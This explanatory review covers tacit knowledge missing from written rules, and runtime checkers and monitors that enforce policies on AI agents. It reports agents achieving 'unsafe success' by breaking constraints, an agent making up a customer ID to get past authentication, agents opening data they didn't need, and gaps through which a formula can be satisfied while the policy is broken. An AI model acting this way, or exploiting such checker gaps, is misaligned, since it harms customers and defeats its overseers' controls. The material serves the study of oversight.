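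An adviser's duty to act in a client's best interest is hard to write as a complete set of rules because almost any fact about the client can matter. Suppose an agent recommends a fund that charges 1.5% a year to a customer with $100,000 to invest, when a nearly identical fund charges 0.2%. The agent has disclosed the fee and matched the fund to the customer's risk tolerance, so it passes both checks, yet the customer pays $1,300 a year more for almost the same investment. The firm could add a rule to recommend the cheapest comparable fund. But the cheaper fund might lock up the money for five years, and the customer might need it next year to buy a house. The firm could add an exception for lock-up periods, but it would still have to decide which other differences make two funds no longer "comparable".

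A standard covers the expensive fund before anyone has written a rule about it. It is also harder to evade than a list of rules, because a firm that knows every rule can design a product that satisfies them all and still harms the customer. But under a standard, an agent can't always determine beforehand whether it is complying, and two reviewers may disagree afterwards.

A firm can combine the two approaches for an adviser's agent. A monitor can block a recommendation until the agent has disclosed the fees, and can require a reason whenever a cheaper fund with the same holdings exists. A person can then judge whether the reason is good enough. The monitor's approval would mean only that the agent had met the listed conditions, so the firm couldn't treat it as proof that the advice was in the customer's best interest.

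That arrangement only works if a person has time to decide, and there may not be time when a robot is beside someone on the floor. Calinescu and colleagues therefore treat cancellation as a valid result of their method. They recommend not deploying the robot if the people involved can't agree on the rules or if it can't detect what the rules depend on.

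## What fails when the written rules omit what practitioners know?

The care robot's original rules stopped it from calling for help when a person was unconscious because they left out something every carer knows, that a person who doesn't answer may be unable to. Rules for people omit a lot of such knowledge because they can rely on readers to know it, but a program can't fill the gap. If a company builds both the agent's instructions and the monitor from the same text, both have the same gap, so neither raises an alarm.

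### Unwritten, unsayable and shared

Researchers use "tacit knowledge" to mean several things that call for different remedies. Some tacit knowledge is merely unwritten. For example, everyone in an office may know who signs forms when the manager is away, and any of them could name that person if asked.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts one of his examples, a pianist who falters when he attends to his fingers. The sociologist Harry Collins added a kind of knowledge that belongs to a group's practice, which he didn't expect anyone to make explicit in the foreseeable future. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of knowing how far people in a given place must actually follow the rules of public behaviour.

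| Knowledge | Example in an accounts office | What a rule-writer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten | Who approves payments when the manager is away | Someone to ask |
| Hard to put into words | Recognizing a forged invoice at a glance | Many examples of the clerk's decisions |
| Held by the group | How late a report can be before anyone minds | Someone who belongs to the group and can judge new cases |

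A program may be able to calculate what people can't put into words. Collins thought that physics could in principle explain how to ride a bicycle, but that riders can't compute fast enough to use the explanation. A computer is fast enough to use it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues instead that the obstacle is structural, so more computing power wouldn't remove it.

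### The bottleneck in expert systems

This problem made earlier rule-based programs expensive to build. Expert systems apply rules that specialists supply. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) names DENDRAL, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1960s and 1970s, as the first expert system. It worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and its success persuaded people that a program needs extensive, explicit knowledge of its field.

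Companies built many expert systems in the 1980s, and getting knowledge out of experts became the bottleneck. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes: interviews depend on what experts can put into words, and somebody then has to analyse and organise the answers by hand, so an organisation can do this for only a small part of what its staff know.

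*4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) argues that CommonKADS, a standard method for building knowledge-based systems, wrongly assumes that experts can state everything they know. In the paper's example, an analyst knows that inventory problems caused a poor sales figure but can explain this only by saying "I just see the pattern."

### A $250 expense

Even simple procedures have gaps. In their work on regenerating an agent's instructions, Nakayama and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a manager's approval for expenses above $250.

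| What the rule leaves open | Two possible readings | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| The exact boundary | More than $250; $250 or more | A bill for exactly $250 |
| Which amount counts | Before tax; after tax | A $240 chair with 8% tax, or $259.20 |
| Who approves | The employee's manager; the purchasing manager | Any expense above the limit |
| What to do if the manager is away | Wait; ask the director | A request during the manager's holiday |
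| How to reach the manager | Email; an approval system | Any request, if the company accepts only one |

The paper's sample procedure shows how easily an attempt to fill one gap can create another. The procedure covers expenses "under" $250 and excludes those "over" it, so neither rule applies to a bill for exactly $250. It also tells the employee to ask the manager of the purchasing department. The agent's first version of the instructions asks users to name their "direct approver", and the developer's corrected version takes the manager's email address from the user's personnel profile. Such profiles usually list a person's own manager, so both versions would probably send the request to the wrong person.

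Nakayama and colleagues tested whether a model could rebuild a developer's corrected instructions from a revised procedure and a file of saved details. They didn't measure how well agents handle expenses with and without those corrections. In an early test on three workflows, eight of nine rebuilt versions worked like the developer's. A judging model later accepted 58% of the rebuilt versions, but only 29% when it didn't see a report that classified the saved details.

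The original expense procedure has 21 lines. The revised one has 72, or about 446 with the saved details. Much of the added material, such as a five-stage timetable for chasing late approvals and four levels of backup approver, doesn't record any real company's practice. A language model wrote the original procedure, another program listed its gaps, and a developer filled them. The experiment therefore shows that software can preserve a developer's decisions, which is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone captured what experienced staff know.

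### Contracts that nobody wrote down

A clerk who receives a bill for exactly $250 will notice that the rule is unclear. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that give no such warning. It studies coding agents working on specialised software, where one component often relies on another to behave in a way that no document mentions.

In one task, an agent had to write a function that sets up a document search. The software converts passages of text into lists of numbers and finds the passages closest to a user's question. Another component puts each question into a template before converting it, so the new function had to put the passages into the same template. It also had to register its language model in a shared directory, because other components look for the model there and silently use a default if they don't find it. The agent did neither, and its function ran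 without errors but failed every test. The agent's reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed a gap.

Giving the agent all the code that each function depends on raised the share of tasks it solved from 19.1% to about 23%. Letting it explore the project and summarize what it found added very little. The researchers' system, PRAXIS, has the agent practise instead. It deletes the body of an existing function, has the agent rewrite it, and compares the new version's results with the original's. The agent writes notes on the differences, and the system attaches them to the relevant code and shows them whenever an agent opens that code.

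| Model | Tasks solved without PRAXIS | With PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 still solved 27.5% of the tasks when its notes came from reading the source code and not from practice, so nearly two-thirds of its gain needed no practice. This suggests that analysing the code can recover at least some of this knowledge, though Jiang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that it can't. They call the missing contracts tacit, but they state each one in a sentence or two. In Shaw's terms the contracts are closer to implicit knowledge, which a reader could in principle infer from other information, such as the code that prepares the questions.

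Sometimes even the owner of a component doesn't know which parts of it other teams depend on. Shaw recounts a talk by an engineer whose software measured silicon wafers in a chip factory. When he changed data he had meant only for internal use, other teams complained because they had come to depend on it. Interviewing him beforehand wouldn't have revealed the rule "do not change this data".

### Missing goals and missing limits

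An agent can keep working when a limit is missing, though it usually gets stuck without a goal. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 computer tasks, using 20 combinations of model and agent software. It made each task's goal, background information or constraints ambiguous, or removed them. Unclear goals lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

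Some of that fall was unavoidable, because the test held agents to restrictions nobody had told them about. But an agent whose instructions omit what practitioners know is in the same position. It can complete the work while breaking a restriction it was never given, and someone who checks only the result won't notice.

For runs in which an agent asked for clarification, Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if it had received complete information. The agent would have completed much of the unfinished work, but most of the violations would have remained. An agent has little reason to ask about a restriction that it doesn't know exists.

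In other cases an agent could find the restriction by inspecting its environment. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models requests such as deleting old documents to free up space, where a reasonable person would expect the agent to spare active projects and files without backups. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the unstated requirements in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. Newer models may do much better, and the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed. The test included only requirements that two outside reviewers agreed any user would share, so it doesn't cover customs specific to one workplace.

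### When expert advice made agents worse

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Buildrix* that whether supplying missing knowledge prevents failures depends on what the knowledge is about. They collected eight tasks that building engineers had already completed, such as predicting how many people would occupy a building the next day. Each engineer first described the task as if assigning it to a colleague. A language model then questioned the engineer until the request specified the inputs, the output files, the scoring and so on. Finally, the engineer added advice on how to do the work.

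| Cause of failure | Initial request | Structured request | Structured request with expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear requirements | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty software environment | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Agent's mistake, weak method or unfinished run | 4 | 19 | 30 |
| All failures | 120 of 126 runs | 30 of 143 | 45 of 142 |

In matched runs, the structured requests raised the success rate from 5% to 76%. But most of the details missing from the initial requests hardly counted as expertise. Agents often did reasonable work and delivered it in a form that the scoring program couldn't use, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones. The engineers needed a median of 65 minutes and 16 rounds of questions to write a complete request, although nearly all of them had built agents.

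The engineers' advice then lowered the success rate from 79% to 68%. One reason is that agents followed it too closely. In a task about a heat pump, the agent copied the engineer's method step by step in 15 of the 18 runs with advice, and got the engineer's score of 94.4. In eleven other runs, the agent looked more closely at the errors at each outdoor temperature, found a cold-weather operating mode that the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5.

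Eight tasks are too few to conclude that expert advice generally harms agents. The advice improved the average score on two of them, and four of the 15 additional failures came from the software environment. The result is compatible with the gains from PRAXIS because the notes in PRAXIS mostly concern what the finished code must do, whereas much of the advice in Buildrix concerned how to do the work. This is a reason for people writing constraints to ask experts what must be true of the result, and to require the experts' preferred method only if the method itself matters, as it does when a bank must verify a customer.

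### Work as written and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish work as procedure writers imagine it from work as people do it. The gap is large enough that employees can protest by "working to rule", or following every instruction exactly to slow the work down.

Part of the gap comes from information that never reaches the written record. Shaw describes a visit to a chemical plant that had just opened a central control room. Managers had expected better control because staff could see data from the whole plant in one place, but were disappointed. Experienced operators had anticipated problems from small signs as they walked around, such as a change in a machine's sound or a whiff of oil, and they noticed none of these from the control room. This is one person's recollection, without measurements, but it illustrates a problem that better interviews can't solve. Even if an operator stated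 the rule "inspect the pump if it smells of oil", a monitor couldn't apply it without a sensor for the smell, which is a vocabulary gap like the ones in the driving rules.

Following a rule literally can also cause the harm that the rule exists to prevent. Shaw retells an accident that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described about forty years ago. A computer controlled the intensity of the reaction in a chemical reactor by adding a catalyst. It was programmed to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers understood these variables to include temperature and pressure, but the programmers understood them as values in the software, such as the catalyst valve's setting. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve, so the computer left it open and the reactor overheated.

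| After the fault | Temperature | Programmers' reading | Engineers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer leaves the valve open | Rises | Satisfied | Violated |
| The computer adjusts the valve to hold the temperature | Steady | Violated | Satisfied |

A monitor built on the programmers' interpretation would have reported full compliance during the accident and blocked the action that could have prevented it. Any of the engineers could have explained what they meant by "controlled variables", but apparently nobody realized the term needed explaining.

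### Asking, watching and correcting

Interviews work best for knowledge that experts can state but haven't written down. Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, interviewed two specialists at the engineering company Siemens for 60 to 90 minutes each about how to chart the results of simulations. They turned clear rules into code, such as checking first whether a simulation has settled on an answer, and put matters of judgement into the model's prompt. Average chart quality rose from 0.85 to 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 3. They describe the matters of judgement as tacit, but a program could check at least one of them, the rule to use dashed lines for values that haven't settled.

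A large organisation also has to find out whom to ask. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that questions one employee after another, collecting facts about a company database and following up suggestions about who might know more. The agent recovered all the facts in 94.9% of 864 trials. However, the employees were simulated by language models and could simply state each fact, whereas real employees forget, misremember and sometimes prefer not to answer.

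Watching experts work might reveal knowledge they can't put into words. Cho and colleagues compared this approach with interviewing experts, using mathematics tutoring as the test. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and written a three-step guide to answering a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write its own guide from 320 conversations that included expert replies. Novice tutors who used the model's guide came about half a point closer to the experts' scores, on a ten-point scale, than those who used the interview guide. A guide that the model wrote without seeing any conversations was no better than the interview guide.

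The experiment is good evidence that records of behaviour contain useful information, but weaker evidence that the experts couldn't put that information into words. The model's guide mainly helped novices sound more caring, and it devoted two steps to acknowledging effort and encouraging the pupil. The interview guide also mentioned encouragement, but as one of ten options within a step. When the researchers limited the model to three steps, its advantage over the interview guide was no longer statistically significant. The interview guide's layout may have contributed to its weaker results as much as the experts' inability to explain what they knew.

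Observation is also limited because many different methods can fit the same observations, as *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) acknowledges. Suppose a supervisor approves 40 refunds for regular customers, all below $200, and refuses ten for new customers, all above $200. "Approve regular customers" and "approve refunds below $200" both match all 50 decisions. The supervisor's decision on a $300 request from a regular customer would distinguish the two rules, but such a request may not arrive for months.

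Someone could ask the supervisor about that request today. People can often judge a case even when they can't state the rule behind their judgement, so it may be better to ask experts for verdicts than for rules. Vernie and Grabmair used a solver to find cases where two readings of a law give different results, and the same solver could be used to choose which cases to ask experts about. This method would still miss any consideration that no candidate rule mentions.

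Weber and Taneja propose letting an agent learn from corrections and giving it more freedom as people correct it less often. They acknowledge that the main weakness is that a falling correction rate can mean either that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Corrections also come only after a mistake, which is acceptable when an agent is drafting a letter but not when it is controlling a chemical reactor.

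### Do language models hold tacit knowledge?

The remaining option is to ask language models, instead of people, for what the written rules omit. RAFT, the system that three models helped build for testing trading software, depends on this. Xue and colleagues write that such models already encode "a wealth of tacit regulatory knowledge" and that RAFT makes it explicit.

Language models may have tacit knowledge in one sense. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, under which a system has tacit knowledge if it represents a rule implicitly and the rule causes its behaviour. A model could know exchange rules in this way even if it learned them all from published rulebooks. A model that meets this definition may therefore still lack the rules that practitioners left unwritten, which are the ones needed when a rulebook has gaps.

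Text can record what people do as well as what they say they do, so models can learn from it practices that nobody has explicitly described. The objection to Xue and colleagues that models can know only what somebody has written down therefore goes too far. GPT-4o found a pattern in the tutoring conversations that the interview guide had failed to bring out. RAFT's models also received past test cases, which record how experienced testers work and could contain habits that no tester had ever put into words.

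The elements RAFT extracted look much more ordinary. Any trader could have listed "Price" and "Quantity", and would probably have added market value, which RAFT's vocabulary lacks. Using three models doesn't fix this omission, because models trained on similar text are likely to omit the same things.

RAFT therefore seems to have saved experts the work of writing down what they could easily have said. That is valuable, since this work held back expert systems, but knowledge that experts could easily have stated isn't tacit in Polanyi's or Collins's sense. Xue and colleagues could test this further by removing the past test cases from the prompts. If the results stayed the same, the models would have needed only what was already in published text. If they got worse, the difference would show how much RAFT had learned from the testers' practice.

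## Does checking an agent against extracted rules make it comply?

A company can put its extracted rules in an agent's prompt and trust the agent to follow them, or it can have another program check what the agent does. Trusting the agent is cheaper, but agents often break rules that are in their prompts.

### Agents that have only the text

Song and colleagues designed LogiSafetyBench to measure this. The GPT-5 results on smart-home tasks come from this benchmark, whose 240 tasks are divided equally among EU payment law, HIPAA's security rule and the European standard for connected devices.

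LogiSafetyGen builds each task backwards from a correct solution. GPT-5-mini extracts rules and writes them as temporal-logic formulas, and a program discards any formula that mentions a tool the agent doesn't have. Another program searches for a working sequence of tool calls that satisfies every formula, such as "create user, verify, grant access". LogiSafetyGen then deletes the safety step, in this case verification, and a model turns the rest into a request to create a user and grant them access. The agent has to write a Python program that fulfils the request, and infer from the regulation that the program must verify the user before granting access.

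Before the test, the paper's seven authors checked the formulas and kept only the 73.9% that all of them accepted. So about a quarter were wrong or doubtful, even though every formula had to follow one of two simple patterns. The authors' agreement also isn't an independent legal opinion.

An agent can fail in three ways. It can fail the task without breaking a rule, fail the task and break a rule, or finish the task by breaking a rule. Song and colleagues call the last "unsafe success". It is the most dangerous because a company that checks only whether the customer got access would count it as a success.

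GPT-5 did almost perfectly on the payment tasks, which involve four safety tools. On the smart-home tasks, which involve ten, its pass rate fell from 75% to 28% when the request gave only a goal. Song and colleagues interpret the drop as a shift towards unsafe behaviour, though their example is a different model, Gemini Pro, whose unsafe successes rose in healthcare. Within the GPT-5 family, larger models broke fewer rules, but Gemini Pro often broke more than the smaller Gemini Flash.

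The formulas test only the order of calls, but a separate check compares the final state with the expected one. The test would therefore catch an agent that transferred $500 when the user asked for $50, but not one that transferred the requested amount even though it was over a legal limit.

*Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* tests newer models on ten scenarios in which following an ordinary-looking instruction would break a particular provision of the EU AI Act or the GDPR. The eighteen frontier models complied with the law in 14% to 56% of cases, according to a panel of AI judges. To comply, the models had to refuse an instruction, which is harder in one respect than adding a missing step, so these figures aren't comparable with GPT-5's 28%.

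Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested three agents (Singapore AISI, 2026). None was both fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. Agents often completed a task but opened data they didn't need or sent data to the wrong person, which is another example of unsafe success.

### Three kinds of outside check

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed corrective action or have the model reconsider. The checks take a few milliseconds.

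Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in their test sets. The rules caught over 90% of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. They also stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous task and kept a simulated car within the law in all eight driving scenarios. Because the rule-writers knew the risks in advance, these results show that the language can express such rules, but not how many risks someone without that knowledge would miss.

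ShieldAgent instead takes its rules from regulations and company policies. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract the rules, then repeatedly split vague ones into more concrete ones and merge duplicates. The system groups the rules by the action they concern. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant group, uses models and other tools to decide which predicates are true, and runs code to test each rule.

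A broken rule doesn't automatically block the action. Some extracted rules are wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly would cause many false alarms, so each rule *r* has a weight θᵣ learned from actions labelled safe or unsafe. The system compares two possibilities, one with the action and one without it. The probability of each is proportional to

exp(Σ θᵣ), summed over the rules it satisfies.

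ShieldAgent allows the action if its probability minus that of not acting is at least a threshold ε. Suppose the action breaks one rule of weight θ and the two possibilities are otherwise the same. If their probabilities add up to 1, the difference is:

(1 − e^θ) / (1 + e^θ)

This is −0.15 for a weight of 0.3 and −0.91 for a weight of 3. With ε at −0.2, the agent may break the lighter rule but not the heavier one. A company might accept this for a style guideline, but would have to make sure no legal duty got a low weight.

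In tests on recorded web sessions, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe sessions. Its designers produced the unsafe sessions by attacking an agent until it broke at least one extracted policy. The attacks would therefore not have targeted any duty that GPT-4o had failed to extract. The filter trial in Policy→Tests has a similar weakness.

ShieldAgent did less well when it gave an agent feedback during its tasks. The agent complied with policy more often in all six environments, but many violations remained in some of them. On the software platform GitLab, the share of completed tasks that complied rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a policy. On a maps website, the share rose from 67.9% to 80.5%.

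Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing its tool call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, wrote the policies of τ-bench's simulated shop and airline as formulas by hand. A solver tests whether adding the call to the trace would violate a formula. If it would, Agent-C backs up and makes the model choose differently. Commercial models don't expose the probabilities this needs, so with them Agent-C rejects the whole violating call and asks for another. If it never gets a permitted call, it issues a harmless error message.

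The formulas can refer to data as well as the sequence of actions. One requires that, before the agent looks up an order, it has identified a customer and the order belongs to that customer.

| Agent in τ-bench | Complied with the formulas: alone → with Agent-C | Also completed the task: alone → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
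| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |

The weakest agent gained the most. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 malicious requests for the shop. Sonnet carried out 29.4% of them without Agent-C and none with it. Qwen3-32B took 44% longer on ordinary tasks with checking than without it.

### Complying with a formula and breaking the law

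The 100% scores follow from the design. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the specification, it still does after any call that Agent-C allows. This property, called soundness, concerns only the formula. It doesn't guarantee that the formula permits exactly what its source permits, a separate property usually called fidelity.

Under the shop's policy, refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The printed formula, which Kamath and colleagues call a faithful translation, accepts the original method or any payment name that contains "gift_card". An agent could therefore satisfy the formula and still break the policy by sending a refund to another customer's gift card. The refund tool might reject the wrong card, but Agent-C's proof wouldn't prevent the refund.

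A traffic rule from Wang and colleagues shows how the same problem can lead to a breach of the law. They had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the driving tests. One law in the set limits cars to 30 km/h in fog or rain, but o1's rule enforced the limit only in the fast lane. If W means fog or rain, F means that the car is in the fast lane and v is its speed in km/h, the law and the rule come to this:

- Law: □(W → v ≤ 30)
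- o1's rule: □((W ∧ F) → v ≤ 30)

| What the car does in fog | o1's rule | Correct formula | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at 25 km/h in the fast lane | Satisfied | Satisfied | Obeyed |
| Drives at 50 km/h in the fast lane | Violated | Violated | Broken |
| Drives at 50 km/h in another lane | Satisfied | Violated | Broken |
| Drives at 50 km/h in any lane while its sensor reports clear weather | Satisfied | Satisfied | Broken |

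The checker works as designed in every row. A sound checker running o1's rule would give 100% conformance to a car that drives at 50 km/h in the slow lane for an hour. In the last row, even the correct formula doesn't help, because the predicate W is false in the trace even though there is fog.

Language models can sometimes write good formulas. The small model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the shop's tasks while complying, whether Agent-C enforced specifications written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or by hand. The 100% conformance in that test is weak evidence that the generated specifications are good, because Agent-C guarantees conformance to whatever specification it enforces. The identical completion rate is better evidence, but it comes from one short policy.

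### Agents that can't recover from a block

A blocked agent still has to find a permitted way to do its job. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested whether two small open models could do this on the same shop and airline tasks. A second copy of the model read the policy and judged each proposed action, so enforcement depended on a language model's judgement, as it did with AIR's guardrails.

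In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After at least one rejection, GPT-OSS-20B finished 21% of the simpler tasks, and success on the harder shop tasks was close to zero. Many violations came from agents that made up a customer's ID to get past authentication. With the checks, the models also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

According to the paper's abstract, the checker could intercept 94% of non-compliant actions. In the main text, 94% is instead the share of *runs* in which the checker intervened, and a checker can intervene in a run and still miss other violations. The system also let some known violations through, because after three rejected attempts in a turn it carried out the last proposal anyway, though Sah and colleagues did count any resulting breach.

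Kamath and colleagues got much better results on these benchmarks, and their checks raised the completion rate. They used different models, exact formulas and a program that never let a forbidden call through. Sah and colleagues also cut conversations off after 15 or 30 turns, which left agents less time to recover. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding rests on this single study, so it doesn't show that outside checks generally prevent agents from finishing their work. Still, it gives companies a reason to measure safe completions as well as blocked actions.

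### Amazon's checks on answers

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks test what a chatbot says. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe the two stages in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. First, a language model translates a policy into variables and logical rules. Experts can read these in structured English, test them and correct them. Then three models separately translate each question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations, and by default the check continues only if all three support the same claim.

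The answer is "valid" if the conclusion must be true given the policy and the premises. In one example, a park charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and the park adds 10% tax at the end. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission, but anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

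The solver found that with $15 of credits, which cost $9, she would pay about $35.34 and could get in. The chatbot's answer looks right if credits are ignored, because she would then pay $35.75. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, acting as judges, both accepted it.

Bayless and colleagues report over 99% soundness, but here the word has a different meaning from Agent-C's. They define it as:

1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all answers checked)

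A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The table gives results for 1,566 checks, of which 1,047 involved valid answers.

| Method | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, one translation | 354 | 22 | 6.2% | 98.6% | 31.7% |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 234 | 21 | 9.0% | 98.7% | 20.3% |
| Amazon, all three agree | 176 | 13 | 7.4% | 99.2% | 15.6% |
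| Three language model judges, all agree | 330 | 26 | 7.9% | 98.3% | 29.0% |

Requiring three matching translations raised soundness to 99.2% but cut recall to 15.6%, so the system rejected more than five of every six valid answers. Its approvals were no more reliable than before, with about one in 14 wrong, compared with one in 16 for a single translation. The number of wrong approvals fell mostly because the system approved fewer answers overall.

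Nobody had corrected the rules used for these results. When people spent several hours correcting the rules extracted from an airline's refund policy, recall rose from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But only 18 of the 62 test answers were invalid, and the team had used some of the tests while making corrections. Even if all 18 had been new, a checker that wrongly approved 15% of invalid answers would have about a one-in-twenty chance of approving none of them.

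The system checks statements, not actions, so a chatbot could correctly tell a customer that he isn't entitled to a refund and then issue one anyway. Singapore AISI found such mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did. The solver also takes its premises from the conversation. If a customer falsely says that the airline denied him boarding, the solver can accept "you are eligible for a refund" as valid, so an agent would still need to check the airline's records before paying the refund.

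### Reading facts and applying rules separately

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) divides the work as MedDEx does for clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 4.7 translates a policy into a logic program once. For each question, a smaller model fills in a list of facts without seeing the policy, and a solver applies the rules.

The table compares this method with putting the policy in the prompt. Where the researchers tried two prompts, the table uses the better one. The figures are the share of answers that were exactly right.

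| Task | GPT-OSS-120B: prompt → logic | Granite 8B: prompt → logic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 0.38 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.61 |
| Income tax | 0.10 → 0.31 | 0.00 → 0.31 |
| Basketball salary rules | 0.25 → 0.48 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Judging workplace conduct | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.96 → 0.93 |

On baggage fees, the same logic program gave perfect results with one model's facts but only 61% correct answers with Granite's, so Granite's errors must come from misread or missing facts. On income tax, all four models scored exactly 0.31 despite their different sizes, most likely because the shared tax program is wrong or incomplete. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of the encoded policies have gaps, though they don't connect these to the tax score.

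The logic made no consistent difference on workplace conduct. Rules such as "do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol" are logically simple. The hard part is judging what happened, and the language model does that in both methods. The prompted models in the study were fairly weak, so the logic's advantage on fees and taxes may be smaller for the leading models of late 2026.

Calculating baggage fees also required a choice that affects what passengers pay. In 94 of the 300 cases, the program had more than one possible answer, because the total can depend on which bag counts as the free one. The researchers set the solver to choose the lowest total. An airline that wanted a different result would have to specify it in its policy.

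### False alarms

A rule can also be too strict. When o1 wrote rules for the household robot, it turned a warning about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. The hand-written version checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet. Even with the hand-written rules, the robot completed slightly fewer safe tasks, 54.3% compared with 58.6%.

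Kamath and colleagues' printed formula for identifying customers may have a similar fault. The shop accepts either an email address or a name and postcode, but the formula accepts only a successful search by email. Unless another formula covers the alternative, Agent-C would refuse to open an order for a customer who had properly identified herself by name and postcode, and the agent would still have perfect conformance.

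*AGENTSPEC* gives 95.56% as both the precision of o1's household rules and the share of risky cases they stopped. The second description conflicts with the recall of 70.96%, because recall is the share of risky cases stopped. Neither number gives the share of safe actions that the rules block. A company would need that false alarm rate to decide whether it could tolerate the interruptions.

### When the check returns "unknown"

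Amazon's system has several verdicts besides "valid" and "invalid", and they call for different responses.

| Verdict | What it means | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | The answer depends on a fact that nobody has stated | Ask for the fact |
| Translation ambiguous | The three translations disagree | Rephrase the answer, or clarify overlapping variables |
| No translation | The encoded policy has no variable for something in the text | Send the case to a person and extend the policy |
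| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy, or its rules contradict each other | Check the facts, then correct the rules |

The system returned an "impossible" verdict for a passenger who had been denied boarding, because two rules translated from the airline's policy contradicted each other. One refused refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and the other granted them after denied boarding. The second should have been translated as an exception to the first. A system without an "impossible" verdict would have answered "not valid" and refused the refund without exposing the mistake.

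A language model can resolve some of these verdicts by revising the answers. On answers about six companies' policies, the share that the checker accepted rose from 10.8% to 43.9% after a model revised them three times using the checker's feedback. Most of the gain came from adding conditions missing from the original answers. Revision helped less with ambiguous or missing translations, which usually required correcting the policy model. The same checker provided the feedback and judged the revised answers, so some of the newly accepted answers may still be wrong.

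AgentSpec's conditions can only be true or false, so a missing fact can cause the same problem as the missing blood test in the metformin example. Suppose the software records any failed lookup as false. The transfer rule has the condition "not a verified family member", so a failed lookup makes that condition true and the agent asks the user. A driving rule in the same paper applies when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. If the distance sensor fails, that condition is false and the car doesn't slow down.

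The right default when a fact is missing depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action. A program can let an agent look up a flight time and record the uncertainty, but it should hold a payment until the fact arrives or a person decides. A moving car can't wait for either, so its designers have to choose a fallback in advance, such as slowing down whenever the distance sensor fails.
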